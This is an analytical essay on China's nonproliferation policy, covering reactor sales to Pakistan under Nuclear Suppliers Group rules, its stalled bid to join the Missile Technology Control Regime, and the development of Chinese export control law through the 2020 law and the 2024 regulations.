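The United States had weakened its case by winning an exemption for India in 2008. Like Pakistan, India has nuclear weapons, has never joined the NPT and does not accept full-scope safeguards. George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a nuclear deal in July 2005. The United States, with France and Russia, then pressed the NSG to lift its ban on nuclear trade with India. India agreed to put eight more power reactors under safeguards, to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and to work towards a treaty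 banning the production of material for bombs. China went along with the exemption but told the group it favoured "non-discrimination".

Washington found it harder to object to China's reactor sales to Pakistan after pressing China to accept reactor sales to India. But India's suppliers, unlike China, had asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group for an exemption and received it. India also made concessions that Pakistan could not easily match. IDSA points out that all of Pakistan's significant uninspected facilities are military, so it had no civilian reactors left to open to inspection in exchange.

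Some analysts have described the Chashma sale as China's answer to the Indian deal. The Indian author rejects this because Pakistan's announcement in April 2005 came three months before the American one, which was kept so secret that even senior members of Congress did not expect it. This timing shows that China was willing to sell the reactors regardless of the Indian deal. The exemption may still have mattered, because China and Pakistan agreed to build the reactors only in October 2008 and arranged the financing later. Hibbs wrote that the Indian deal was a "game changer" for both countries. Most likely it made it diplomatically easier for China to go ahead with a sale it already wanted to make.

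### Karachi and Chashma-5

China's reactor sales to Pakistan continued after Chashma-4. In 2013 China reportedly promised to build two much larger reactors at Karachi, with a loan of $6.5 billion. These reactors became the first exports of CNNC's Hualong One design. India protested to China and the NSG. In August 2016 China said that its supply of reactors followed the group's norms, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms*.

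In June 2023 Pakistan signed a $4.8 billion contract with China for a fifth reactor at Chashma. World Nuclear News' *Dome installed at Pakistan's Chashma unit 5* (2026) reports that Pakistan's regulator licensed the reactor on 26 December 2024 and that builders poured the first concrete four days later. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif and Chinese officials attended a ceremony for raising the inner dome. The reactor is due to start generating electricity in September 2030.

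| Reactor | Date of deal | Approximate size | Status under NSG rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chashma-1 | 1991 | 300 MW | Agreed before China joined |
| Chashma-2 | May 2004 | 300 MW | Agreed before China joined |
| Chashma-3 and 4 | October 2008 | 320 MW each | Disputed |
| Karachi-2 and 3 | 2013 | 1,100 MW each | Disputed |
| Chashma-5 | June 2023 | 1,200 MW | Disputed; under construction |

In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service restated the American view that only the first two reactors are consistent with China's commitments. The four disputed reactors already in operation make up more than four fifths of Pakistan's nuclear capacity, which World Nuclear News puts at 3,262 megawatts.

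The reactors serve a civilian purpose. Nuclear power supplied 6 per cent of Pakistan's electricity in 2011 and about 17 per cent in 2026.

### Breach, interpretation or precedent

China's best argument rests on the guidelines' exemption for earlier "agreements or contracts". In 1993 a working group of NSG members tried to clarify the conditions of supply but left these words undefined. An agreement can be much looser than a contract, which normally specifies a reactor and a price. China and Pakistan signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in September 1986 that has no end date and allows for the design and construction of power reactors. Patil (2015) describes it as still the basis of their cooperation. If the 1986 agreement qualifies for the exemption, so does everything China has sold Pakistan since.

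At least one Western government was reluctant to call the sale a violation. In June 2011 a member of the German parliament asked whether the government shared China's view. In the rough translation given by IDSA, an Indian think tank, the reply cited China's statement about the 2003 agreement and concluded that China was therefore not violating the guidelines. IDSA had no reason to favour Pakistan, but its paper also predicted that the NSG would never be able to agree that China was wrong.

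But under this reading, an open-ended agreement would let China sell Pakistan any number of reactors, and the requirement for full-scope safeguards would never apply to the trade that had kept China out of the group. Chinese diplomats did not seem to read the rule this way in 2001. The 1986 agreement was already in force when Sha said that full-scope safeguards could affect future cooperation with Pakistan, and he would have had little reason to worry if that agreement exempted the cooperation. The agreement that China later cited dates from 2003, the year after its officials asked how the grandfather clause worked.

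China therefore has an arguable but weak case that the exemption covers Chashma-3 and Chashma-4. Its case for Chashma-5 is weaker, because it agreed to build that reactor 19 years after joining the NSG, to a design that CNNC developed long after 2003. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China also amended its regulations after joining to make full-scope safeguards a condition of nuclear exports. China therefore needs the same generous reading of the exemption to reconcile these sales with its domestic rules.

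If the recollections from 2004 are accurate, China also went back on what it had told the other members. But the sales did not break the NPT, which permits reactor exports under safeguards, and the NSG's guidelines are not legally binding. The Indian exemption gave China a political defence, but it did not change the rule for Pakistan. In 2010 the NPT's members, including China, reaffirmed by consensus that new supply agreements should require full-scope safeguards.

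The direct risk from the reactors is small, since inspectors can check the fuel. Wolf was more concerned about the contact that such projects create between Chinese and Pakistani scientists, and said China would have to make sure no sensitive information passed between them.

The sales also reduced the pressure on Pakistan to open its other plants to inspection. That pressure was probably weak, because Pakistan had shown since the 1970s that it would put up with a great deal to keep its weapons programme. The sales may have done more to weaken the rule that most countries must accept inspections of all their nuclear activities before they can buy a reactor. Pakistan can buy one while keeping its bomb plants closed to inspectors, as India has been able to do since 2008.

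### How consensus protects a member

The NSG has no secretariat and decides by consensus. A single government can therefore block an exemption, as the United States was ready to do in 2010. But a ruling that a member has broken the guidelines would also need every member's agreement, including the accused member's. China never requested an exemption, so the United States had nothing to block, and the reactors went ahead while the members disagreed.

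Russia had already set a precedent when it claimed that it could send fuel to India's Tarapur reactors under an exception for supplies needed to keep a plant safe. At a special meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in late 2000, some members objected that the exception covered only imminent radiation hazards and that India could avert any danger without outside help. The group could not settle the argument, and Russia supplied the fuel.

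Governments that object to the reactor sales can still use their own trade as leverage. Hibbs noted in 2010 that China needed uranium from Australia, Canada and Kazakhstan, and help from foreign companies to build and export reactors. But a serious threat to cut off these supplies might have driven China out of the NSG just as it was becoming a major exporter. The United States took narrower action over its own products. A Shanghai paint company pleaded guilty in an American court in 2010 to illegally sending American-made coatings to Chashma-2. The reactor still opened in May 2011, and in 2012 a Chinese nuclear construction company pleaded guilty to the same offence.

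In 2011 Hibbs and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment proposed that the NSG set criteria under which countries without full-scope safeguards could qualify for civilian nuclear trade. China and Pakistan would then have had a reason to bring their deals to the group, and the members could have asked for something in return. Hibbs expected fierce opposition from governments unwilling to accommodate nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. The criteria would also have given Pakistan a legitimate way to obtain reactors that it was already getting without making concessions.

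China has used the consensus rule more directly against India, which applied to join the NSG in May 2016 with American support. Pakistan applied a few days later. When the members met in Seoul that June, China insisted that the group first decide how to treat applicants outside the NPT, and India did not get in. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and Multilateral Export Control Mechanisms* (2024) still called strengthening the NPT the "goal and criterion" of the group's work, and credited China with promoting "serious discussions" about who may take part.

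China can defend opposing India's membership while selling reactors to Pakistan, since only membership gives a country a vote on the rules. But keeping India out also suits China's interests, because India could veto any exemption for Pakistan and would oppose the Chashma and Karachi reactors. China has little reason to hurry, as Pakistan is already getting reactors without an exemption. China has itself applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, where the same requirement for consensus has kept it out.

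## The failed application to join the Missile Technology Control Regime

China applied to join the MTCR in July 2004, weeks after it entered the NSG. The members could not agree on the application that October and have never admitted China. Beijing says it applies the regime's guidelines anyway, but it has no say in changing them and has not made the full commitment that members ask of non-members.

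### From objection to application

*Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* (Zaborsky, October 2004) recalls that the regime's founders regarded China as one of the countries that should not get their missile technology. China called the regime discriminatory. According to *Chinese Missile Technology Control* (Rasmussen, 2007), it argued that governments should restrict nuclear, chemical and biological weapons but not the means of delivering them, and that if they did restrict missiles, they should restrict combat aircraft too. This objection had some force, since a fighter can also carry a nuclear bomb and the United States had sold F-16s to Pakistan. The United States replied that ballistic missiles arrive with little warning, are hard to shoot down and cannot be recalled.

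The joint statement of October 1994 named eventual Chinese membership as a shared aim, and in March 1998 the Clinton administration offered to support it. According to *U.S. Renews Effort to Bring China into Missile Control Regime* (Diamond 1998), John Holum, the acting under secretary of state, and Robert Einhorn went to Beijing to find out whether China would extend its 1994 pledge beyond complete missiles. Under the terms in a leaked White House memo, China would adopt all the regime's controls on missile technology and end all missile cooperation with Iran. In return, the United States would also lift the sanctions on satellite launches that dated from the Tiananmen crackdown and let China launch more American satellites. A US official told the Arms Control Association that China refused.

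Diamond reported in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* that when Clinton visited Beijing that June, Jiang Zemin agreed only to "actively study joining" the regime. This gave both presidents something to announce without committing China to anything. In February 1999 an unnamed senior Chinese official told the Financial Times that American missile defences in East Asia would entitle Beijing "not to follow the rules of this regime". At least some Chinese officials evidently saw restraint on missile exports as a concession they could withdraw.

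China approached the regime again in September 2003, when Foreign Minister Li Zhaoxing wrote to its chairman that China was "ready to positively consider membership". The two sides compared Chinese law with the MTCR's annex in Paris the following February and discussed enforcement in Beijing in June. After the Beijing meeting, a Chinese spokesman told reporters that the chairman had promised "positive consideration", according to Rediff. Rasmussen writes that the regime's representatives were largely satisfied with China's control lists. The remaining doubts were about how China applied them.

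Zaborsky thought China hoped membership would let it resume launching American satellites and take part in the International Space Station, and perhaps bring trade concessions. He warned that China might be disappointed. Brazil had joined the regime hoping for help with its failure-prone space rockets, but Washington had pressed it to curb the programme instead.

### Seoul and Madrid

The 34 members met in Seoul from 6 to 8 October 2004, but their public statement did not mention China's application. A US official said members could not reach consensus because of concerns about China's export controls and behaviour, adding, "They're not there yet." The Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* notes that in the weeks before the meeting the United States had sanctioned eight Chinese companies, one of them, Xinshidai, specifically for missile proliferation. Some of the latest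 transfers to Iran allegedly took place while China was negotiating with the regime, according to press leaks.

At the next annual meeting, in Madrid in September 2005, the members did not consider China's application. Anupam Srivastava, an export control specialist who interviewed American and British officials for the Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls*, found that Russia and Britain were more willing than the United States to acknowledge Chinese progress. But he reported that all the other members agreed China still had to do much more to block sensitive exports. The United States was therefore the most determined opponent, but apparently not isolated.

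Washington also objected on military grounds. Zaborsky wrote in SpaceNews that American officials feared China would divert rocket technology from its space programme to missiles like the JL-2. China tested this submarine-launched missile, which could reach parts of the United States from waters near the Chinese coast, in June 2005.

The United States still opposed the application when the members met in Copenhagen in October 2006. Paula DeSutter, the assistant secretary of state responsible for verification, had told a congressional commission the month before that the country's "irregular enforcement" of its own rules gave Washington "deep reservations" about China's intentions.

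A leaked State Department cable records the positions of some other governments in April 2008. Russia wanted the regime to give priority to countries with significant missile capabilities, which would have favoured China. The European Union wanted its remaining member states admitted, and Turkey insisted on judging each applicant separately. The previous annual meeting had ended without consensus to admit anyone. China's conduct was thus not the only reason for the delay. China was one of a dozen applicants, and the regime has admitted only one new member since the Seoul meeting.

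### Would membership have restrained China?

Zaborsky's main argument for admitting China was that a missile regime needs the countries that export missiles. Malta and Cyprus, which were also applying, had no missiles to sell. He warned that leaving China out would encourage it to keep selling to countries of concern, and argued that joint space projects would give it benefits it would risk losing.

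His warning has mostly not come true for sales of complete missiles. Bondaz, Liu and Maitre (2021), in *The Hague Code of Conduct and China*, list the known Chinese transfers and find that exports of complete ballistic missile systems became rare after 1994 and mostly stayed within the regime's formal limits. In 2017 Qatar paraded the Chinese BP-12A, which carries 480 kg for 280 km. Its range would be slightly shorter with a 500 kg warhead, so it stays outside Category I even on the test of inherent capability.

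Saudi Arabia may be a serious exception. Newsweek reported in 2014 that the kingdom had bought Chinese DF-21s, medium-range missiles far above the threshold, in 2007. According to the magazine, Washington tacitly approved the sale on condition that American intelligence could check that the missiles were unable to carry nuclear warheads. Bondaz and colleagues caution that the story relied on a retired Saudi general's statement that proved unreliable. If the report is nevertheless right, the United States accepted a Category I sale three years after leading the opposition to China's membership.

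Chinese entities continued to supply missile parts and materials. In September 2009 the United States gave the other MTCR members a report on Chinese missile proliferation that referred three times to a "lack of political will" in Beijing, according to The Washington Times (2011). The State Department found that in 2018 Chinese entities were still supplying MTCR-controlled items to missile programmes in Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States raised a number of cases with China in 2022, and most were still unresolved in 2023.

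Membership would have taught China more about what Iranian and Pakistani buyers were looking for. Members tell one another which exports they have refused, so that a buyer cannot simply try the next country. They circulated 94 such notices in 2007, 79 of them about goods that were on no control list. But American officials had been giving China the names of suspect companies for years, often without result, so a lack of information was probably not the main reason this trade continued.

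Pressure from other members might have helped more, since China could not have dismissed it as an American campaign. But China kept selling reactors to Pakistan after joining the NSG, and Russia's membership of the MTCR did not settle disputes about its exports. In August 2005 the State Department accused Russian entities of a "continuing pattern" of supplying missile technology to Iran, India and China, among others.

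### Sanctions, technology and a veto

Opponents of admission also feared losing leverage, because the American missile law exempts members of the regime. Zaborsky noted, however, that Washington could still penalise individual companies in member states. It could also use other laws. The Arms Control Association's *Missile Control Regime Focuses on Iran, NK* reports that the United States sanctioned two Russian state companies, Rosoboronexport and Sukhoi, in August 2006 over shipments to Iran.

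Washington kept China out of the regime, which preserved the option of extending missile sanctions to the Chinese government's own space business. It has made little use of that option, and did not sanction the government's activities when it sanctioned Chinese missile suppliers in 2024.

The concern that membership would make it easier for China to get rocket technology was reasonable but easy to overstate. Members treat one another's requests for such technology more leniently, but no member has to approve a sale. In 1998 the State Department held up Sea Launch, a satellite-launching venture between Boeing and companies in Russia, Ukraine and Norway, even though all three countries belonged to the MTCR. It also fined Boeing $10 million for allegedly passing technology to its Russian and Ukrainian partners without following export rules. American officials could have treated China at least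 as strictly as a member. Exclusion also did not stop China's own progress. By 2020 it was making 39 space launches a year, compared with 44 by the United States.

The strongest objection to China's membership was that members share intelligence about suppliers at the regime's meetings, and many of those suppliers are Chinese. The United States could hardly have circulated its 2009 report so freely with a Chinese delegation present. As a member, China could also have vetoed new members and changes to the control list. Zaborsky wrote in 2005 that 16 months of Chinese membership had given the NSG no cause for regret, but China later used its position there to block India from joining.

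The private trade continued after the members refused China's application, and admitting China would probably not have stopped it. The refusal did allow the members to discuss Chinese suppliers without China present.

### Following the guidelines from outside

China often says it follows the MTCR's rules voluntarily, and the regime has a formal procedure for countries that want to do this. According to Spector, a government must commit to the guidelines and annex, including later changes. The regime then recognises it as a unilateral adherent. China is not one of the four adherents listed on the MTCR's *Membership* page, which are Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia.

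Bondaz and colleagues describe China's own, looser commitment as a promise to abide by the original 1987 guidelines, which covered only missiles for nuclear weapons. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2011) says that China "borrowed" the guidelines and annex when it wrote its own regulations in 2002. China can therefore decide for itself whether to adopt later revisions.

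In some respects China's domestic rules go further than this promise. Srivastava found the 2002 control list almost identical to the MTCR's, and the regulations also cover unlisted goods meant for chemical and biological weapons programmes. He found the real gap in licensing, where officials defined military use very narrowly.

In 2011 a subsidiary of one of China's two state missile manufacturers exported heavy vehicles to North Korea, describing them as "off-road trucks". UN investigators later identified them as the likely source of North Korea's launchers for intercontinental missiles. The MTCR controls vehicles designed or modified to launch missiles, so the seller's description could decide whether the rules applied. Because China was outside the regime, other governments could not question that description with it at MTCR meetings and had to rely on the UN or on direct protests.

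The United States does not regard China's promise as equal to membership. Israel is not a member either, but its pledge to the United States to follow the guidelines exempts it from potential sanctions under the missile law, an exemption China has not received.

### The Hague Code of Conduct

China has also stayed out of the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, a voluntary 2002 agreement that restricts exporters much less than the MTCR does and has no list of controlled goods. Subscribing states promise restraint in developing and testing ballistic missiles, publish a yearly outline of their missile policies, and notify one another before launches. By 2021 the code had 143 subscribers, including the United States, Russia and India.

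China took part in the drafting but said in 2004 that the talks had not resolved some of its concerns, which it did not specify. It voted for the UN resolutions supporting the code until 2008 and has abstained on them since 2010. In 2020, 176 countries voted in favour and ten, including China, Pakistan and Syria, abstained.

Bondaz and colleagues attribute China's absence from the Hague Code of Conduct mainly to secrecy about its own forces. By American estimates, China tested up to 220 ballistic missiles in 2020, more than any other country, and announced few of them. The advance notice that the code calls for would give foreign governments time to position their sensors. China also worries that the code could gradually become another set of restrictions on missile exports.

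China does not reject launch notices in principle. Under an agreement signed in 2010 and renewed in 2020, China and Russia give each other at least 24 hours' notice of some launches in the other's direction. The agreement covers only missiles with a range above 2,000 km and makes an exception for "special situations".

The issue arose again after China test-fired an intercontinental missile from a submarine on 6 July 2026. At the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that August, the United States complained that China had not warned every country concerned and had given those it did warn two hours' notice at most, according to CGTN's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026). China's ambassador, Li Chijiang, replied that China had never subscribed to the code and was not bound by it, and that its warnings had been a gesture of goodwill. Global Times'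 *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026) reports that he also accused Washington of double standards. Li was right about the code, but other governments cannot count on warnings that depend on goodwill.

### The application since India's entry

Zee News' *After NSG setback, India joins Missile Technology Control Regime as full member* reported that India joined the MTCR in June 2016, days after Chinese objections had helped to keep it out of the NSG. China was not an MTCR member, so it could not block India there. India can now block China's admission, which means Beijing needs the consent of a rival as well as that of the United States.

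China has kept up contact with the regime, and its senior arms control official met the regime's chair in October 2019. But Bondaz and colleagues found that Chinese scholars, some of whom had once wanted to learn from European export controls, grew more cynical after the refusal. One wrote in 2012 that the regime mainly served Western countries, "especially the United States". Beijing increasingly prefers arrangements open to all states.

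American policy on drones has strengthened that complaint. In 2006 the United States failed to persuade the other members to remove some drone technology from the control list. In July 2020 it acted alone, announcing that it would treat certain large drones with a top speed below 800 km per hour as Category II items, although the list puts them in Category I. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) says the aim was partly to sell more of these drones. The State Department loosened its approach further on 15 September 2025.

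The guidelines allow this because they leave each export to the seller's judgement. But it is harder to insist that China accept the regime's standards in full when the United States, the leading member, reinterprets them for its own exports. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the United States should go further and supply more missiles and drones to selected countries, calling them "widely available weapons of choice". China also objected to treating missiles as a special class of weapon in the 1990s.

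None of this has visibly changed the status of China's application. When NTI stopped updating its page on the regime in April 2026, the page still described the application as "under review", almost 22 years after China submitted it.

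## China's own export control rules, from the 1997 regulations to the 2020 law

China is not a member of the MTCR, so control of its missile exports depends on Chinese law. It did not publish a list of the missile goods it controlled until 2002. Since 1997 it has written control lists close to those of the supplier regimes, passed a comprehensive export control law and raised fines steeply, but it has announced very few cases of punishing anyone for helping a foreign weapons programme.

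### From directives to published rules

Under the planned economy, only a few state companies could trade abroad, and ministries controlled exports by instructing those companies. Lieggi (2010), in *From Proliferator to Model Citizen?*, describes the controls of that period as opaque and based on unpublicised directives. Economic reform made this method unworkable. By 2005, some 400,000 to 500,000 entities had the right to trade abroad, according to *Chasing the Dragon*, a study of China's export controls by RAND, an American research organisation.

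The Chinese official Liu Jieyi presented the country's new missile export rules in 2002. In *Briefing by Director General Liu Jieyi on New Export Controls for Missiles*, he said China had carried out its 1992 missile pledge by "administrative means", and that the move towards a market economy now called for legislation.

The Foreign Trade Law of 1994 provided the legal basis for China's export controls. It let the state restrict exports to protect national security or carry out treaties, and it required control lists (Huang 2012, *Bridging the gap*). China issued rules on chemical exports in 1995 and on nuclear exports in September 1997. Under the nuclear regulations, only companies designated by the State Council could export nuclear goods, and buyers had to accept the conditions that China described to the Zangger Committee that October. The regulations also banned help to nuclear facilities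 closed to inspectors, which turned China's pledge of May 1996 into law.

In June 1998 the State Council's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Control of Nuclear Dual-Use* (1998) extended licensing to dual-use nuclear goods. China had issued rules on arms exports in October 1997 but did not publish a list of the arms they covered until November 2002.

The most important rules came out shortly before meetings with American leaders:

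| Rules | Issued | Meeting that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exports | September 1997 | Jiang Zemin and Bill Clinton in Washington, October 1997 |
| Dual-use nuclear exports | June 1998 | Clinton's visit to Beijing, June 1998 |
| Missile exports | August 2002 | Jiang and George W. Bush, October 2002 |
| Dual-use biological exports | October 2002 | The same meeting, 11 days later |

The summits probably explain when China issued these texts, but they do not explain why China wrote them, since officials must have worked on them for months.

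In December 2003 the State Council Information Office described the new system in a white paper, *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures*. The paper said China had moved from administrative control to control based on law. It also said that China's nuclear, chemical and biological lists covered "virtually all" the items on the international ones, but that its missile list was "generally the same" as the MTCR's.

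Under the white paper, officials judging an application had to consider whether the buyer's country had a programme for weapons of mass destruction, traded closely with a country that had one, was under UN sanctions or had weak export controls. These tests were sensible and much more specific than anything in the missile regulations, but they appeared in a policy statement, which the government could change without amending a regulation.

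China sent the paper to the IAEA on 10 December 2003, according to the IAEA's *Communication of 10 December 2003 from the Permanent Mission* (2004), and applied to join the NSG less than seven weeks later. The Arms Control Association called the paper a "rhetorical progression" that stressed agreement with the United States and played down differences.

### The missile regulations of 2002 and the MTCR

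China published its missile export regulations 21 months after promising them. Premier Zhu Rongji signed them on 22 August 2002, three days before US Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage arrived in Beijing (Gordon 2002, *China Issues Missile Export Controls*).

The control list has two parts. Part I starts with complete missiles, space rockets and drones able to carry 500 kg for 300 km, the MTCR's threshold. Part II contains other missile-related goods and technology. According to Xinhua's *Full Text of China's Regulations on Export Control of Missiles* (2002), the foreign trade ministry licensed Part II exports for civilian use. The arms export rules covered Part I items and Part II items for military use.

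| | MTCR guidelines | China's 2002 regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles above the threshold | Strong presumption of denial | Licence under the arms export rules |
| Factories for such missiles | Prohibited | No outright ban |
| Unlisted goods | Licence if the authorities have warned the exporter | Licence if the exporter knows or should know that the buyer will use them "directly" in a missile programme |
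| Penalties | None | Prosecution, or a fine of one to five times the illegal income |

China's catch-all clause was stricter than the MTCR's in one respect, because an exporter could not simply wait for a warning. The larger difference concerns complete missiles, over which the MTCR calls for particular restraint "regardless of their purpose". None of the 24 articles in the Chinese regulations contains a presumption of denial, and Article 3 calls for "strict control" without saying when officials should refuse an export.

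Huang, by contrast, writes that the regulations follow the MTCR's "presumption of denial" approach because they require specific approval and a licence for each export. But a presumption of denial means that officials should normally refuse applications, and the Chinese text does not specify how they should decide.

The arms export rules do not fill the gap. According to the 2003 white paper, they rest on three principles: an export should strengthen the buyer's capacity for legitimate self-defence, should not harm peace and stability, and should not interfere in the buyer's internal affairs. Pakistan could argue that almost any missile met the first principle. China's 1994 promise not to export missiles above the threshold still stood, but it was a diplomatic statement, and the regulations did not repeat it.

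The catch-all clause also had weaknesses. The word "directly" gave sellers an excuse to export raw materials that had to be processed before going into a missile. In 2005 the Arms Control Association pointed out that a 2004 Chinese administrative law did not allow exports to be blocked on suspicion alone. An official who used the catch-all clause that way might have been breaking that law.

*Beijing's Missile Controls*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, argued from the clause that Washington had accepted a fiction by sanctioning individual companies instead of China, and that the new rules, perhaps unintentionally, ended it. That goes too far, since a company can ship goods without applying for a licence, and the government may not know. But the regulations made it harder for Beijing to describe an unlicensed sale as ordinary trade, because the sale would now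 be a crime or an administrative offence under Chinese law, and other governments could ask what China had done about it.

Richard Boucher of the State Department called the rules a "potentially important step" and said the real measure would be enforcement and fewer sales.

### The Export Control Law of 2020

By 2005 Chinese officials were drafting a single law to replace the separate regulations. The State Council asked for public comments on a draft in June 2017, and the legislature debated it three times between December 2019 and October 2020, according to NPC Observer's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020). The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress set 1 December 2020 as the law's starting date (*Export Control Law of China*, 2020). *China Issues New Export Control Law and Related Policies* (2020), a note for the US Congress, says the law achieved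 China's long-standing aim of bringing the ministries' separate powers under a national framework.

The 2020 law covers dual-use items, military products, nuclear items and anything else whose export China controls for its security or its international obligations. These include services, technology, and data such as technical documents. The law also applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides a controlled item to a foreigner, even if the item never leaves China. This goes further than the 1996 pledge, which covered only help to "facilities". A Chinese scientist now needs a licence to advise a foreign colleague in Beijing if the knowledge is on a control list. A separate catalogue of restricted technologies, dating from 1998, now also covers some AI technology.

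The authorities publish control lists and, with the State Council's approval, can control an unlisted item for up to two years. Before that period ends, they must drop the control, extend it or add the item to a list. They can also ban exports of an item to all destinations or to a particular country, company or person.

The 2020 law's catch-all clause requires an exporter to apply for a licence for an unlisted item if it knows, should know or has heard from the authorities that the item may be used to develop, make or use weapons of mass destruction or their means of delivery. It drops the word "directly" from the 2002 regulations and replaces "will" with "may". The clause also covers terrorism and any danger to China's "national security or interest". Because the law is an act of the legislature, it gives officials a stronger legal basis than the 2002 regulations for acting on a risk alone.

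Under the 2020 law, officials deciding whether to grant an export licence weigh eight factors, including the sensitivity of the item, the destination, the end user and China's "international obligations and commitments". The last phrase probably brings the missile pledges of 1994 and 2000 into Chinese law for the first time, though only as something to consider. The law contains no presumption of denial. A company that is refused a licence can ask for an administrative review, whose outcome is final.

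The exporter must supply a certificate from the buyer or the buyer's government stating who will use the item and for what. The buyer must promise not to change the use or pass the item on without Chinese consent. The authorities can inspect and blacklist buyers that break these promises.

Departments of the State Council and the Central Military Commission share responsibility for export controls. The Ministry of Commerce handles dual-use goods. Only companies with a special permit may export arms, and both the State Council and the Central Military Commission must approve major arms deals. A Chinese company therefore cannot lawfully sell a complete ballistic missile without the country's civilian and military leaders knowing.

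Under the 2020 law, a company that exports without a licence forfeits its illegal gains and is fined five to ten times the value of the deal, or between 500,000 and 5 million yuan if the deal was worth less than 500,000 yuan. The fine is 10 to 20 times the value for dealing with a blacklisted buyer, and three to five times for shippers, banks and online marketplaces that knowingly help an illegal export. The authorities can also refuse a company's licence applications for five years, and anyone convicted of a crime under the law is barred from the trade for life.

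Article 44 of the 2020 law makes people and organisations outside China liable if they break its rules and so endanger China's security or obstruct its non-proliferation duties. The law also covers goods in transit through China, which the Arms Control Association had found largely unregulated in 2005.

Article 48 of the 2020 law allows China to take countermeasures against any country that "abuses" export controls in a way that harms Chinese security or interests. This provision is unrelated to stopping weapons programmes. It appeared as the United States was restricting technology sales to Chinese companies, and it gave Beijing a legal basis for responding in kind. Together with the law's repeated phrase "national security and interest", it allows Beijing to use the same law for non-proliferation or in a trade dispute.

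### What the 2024 regulations changed

For four years the 2020 law operated alongside the old regulations. On 1 December 2024 the State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) replaced four sets of rules, on dual-use nuclear goods, missiles, dual-use biological goods and certain chemicals. It left the 1997 regulations on nuclear equipment and material in place, and it moved missiles above the 500 kg and 300 km threshold to the list of military products.

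A single list of dual-use items took effect on the same day. The Trade Commissioner Service's *China’s dual-use export control regulations*, a Canadian government guide, describes it as the first unified list. The list gave every item a code but did not widen the controls, which still covered about 700 items, according to China Briefing's *China Issues New Export Control Regulations*.

The regulations added several tools that the older rules lacked:

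- The ministry can put a foreign buyer that does not cooperate with checks on a watchlist. Exporters to that buyer must then submit a risk assessment, and the usual deadline for a decision no longer applies.
- Taking an item apart and shipping the pieces to avoid a licence is now an explicit offence.
- Shippers, banks and online marketplaces must report suspected violations.
- The ministry can extend a temporary control twice, so it can last six years.
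- The ministry can apply the rules to goods made abroad that contain specified Chinese items or that rely on specified Chinese technology.

The last of these resembles American rules that Beijing had long condemned as overreach, but it could also help against smuggling. According to an English translator's note, the regulations cover shipments from the mainland to Hong Kong but not from Hong Kong to other countries. Some of the suppliers that Washington has sanctioned over Pakistan's missiles are Hong Kong companies. The ministry could use the new power to follow Chinese goods through such companies.

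Another provision makes outside checks harder. A Chinese company that receives a foreign government's request for a visit or inspection related to export controls must report it at once and may not agree without the ministry's consent. Violations carry a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, or up to 3 million in serious cases. A company wrongly suspected of supplying a missile programme can therefore no longer clear its name by letting foreign inspectors in on its own authority, though China can reasonably insist that foreign officials get permission before inspecting companies on its territory.

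### An unlisted chemical

Suppose a trading company in Dalian receives an order from Dubai for 100 tons of a salt that is not on any control list. Like the sodium perchlorate in the shipments to Iran, the salt can be used to make ammonium perchlorate, an ingredient in solid rocket fuel. The order is worth 1 million yuan, and the company expects a profit of 200,000 yuan.

The trader first has to work out whether the salt is a controlled item. Ammonium perchlorate has been on the missile list since 2002, in grains smaller than 500 micrometres. China Daily's *Regulations on Export Control of Missiles and Missile-related Items and Technologies* (2015) misprints this as 500 mm. The trader's salt is not on the list, so it needs a licence only under the catch-all clause.

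Whether the clause applies depends on what the trader knows or should know. A buyer with no factory, a very large order or a request to deliver to an Iranian port should raise suspicion. Under the 2002 wording, the trader could have argued that nobody would use the salt "directly" in a missile, but that argument no longer works. If in doubt, the trader can ask the ministry, which must answer promptly.

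If the trader applies, it submits the contract, a technical description and the end-user certificate. The ministry has 45 working days to decide, not counting time for expert advice or visits to the buyer. It can also consult the foreign ministry, which had a database of some 300 foreign end users by 2005, according to *Chasing the Dragon*. Chinese diplomats denied having a blacklist of countries but acknowledged an informal one. In the study's assessment, Iran and Pakistan were probably on it.

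An official could still approve the sale. The catch-all clause covers missiles as a means of delivering weapons of mass destruction, and Iran says its missiles carry conventional warheads. An official who accepts this could conclude that the clause does not apply. To refuse the sale, an official can rely on China's pledge of 2000 or on the national interest alone.

A dishonest trader would skip the licensing process and declare the cargo as an industrial chemical. Customs officers can hold a shipment only if they have evidence that it may need a licence, and an unlisted chemical has no control code to alert them. They would need a tip, usually from a foreign intelligence service. The foreign ministry can then use an urgent "red letter" to tell companies and local authorities to stop a particular export, even if the goods are not on any control list.

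The fines show how much the law has changed. Assume that a trader who is caught loses the profit and pays the fine, and that "illegal income" in the 2002 regulations meant profit. A trader who cares only about money will stop when the chance of punishment exceeds the profit divided by the profit plus the fine:

2002 rules: 200,000 / (200,000 + 200,000) = 50%, or 17% at the maximum fine of 1 million yuan

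2020 law: 200,000 / (200,000 + 5,000,000) ≈ 4%, or 2% at the maximum fine of 10 million yuan

Under the 2020 law, China would need to punish only about one such shipment in 25 to make the trade unprofitable, even without counting prison sentences and lost licences. If traders keep selling, they must think the risk is lower than that.

### Penalties for helping weapons programmes

In 2003 the Chinese government said it had punished companies and individuals in "a number of" export control cases, but it named none of them. In May 2004 the Ministry of Commerce announced penalties against two companies, which it also did not name. *Chasing the Dragon* says they had exported missile technology, while the Arms Control Association calls them chemical companies. Both descriptions could be correct, since a chemical company could have exported missile fuel.

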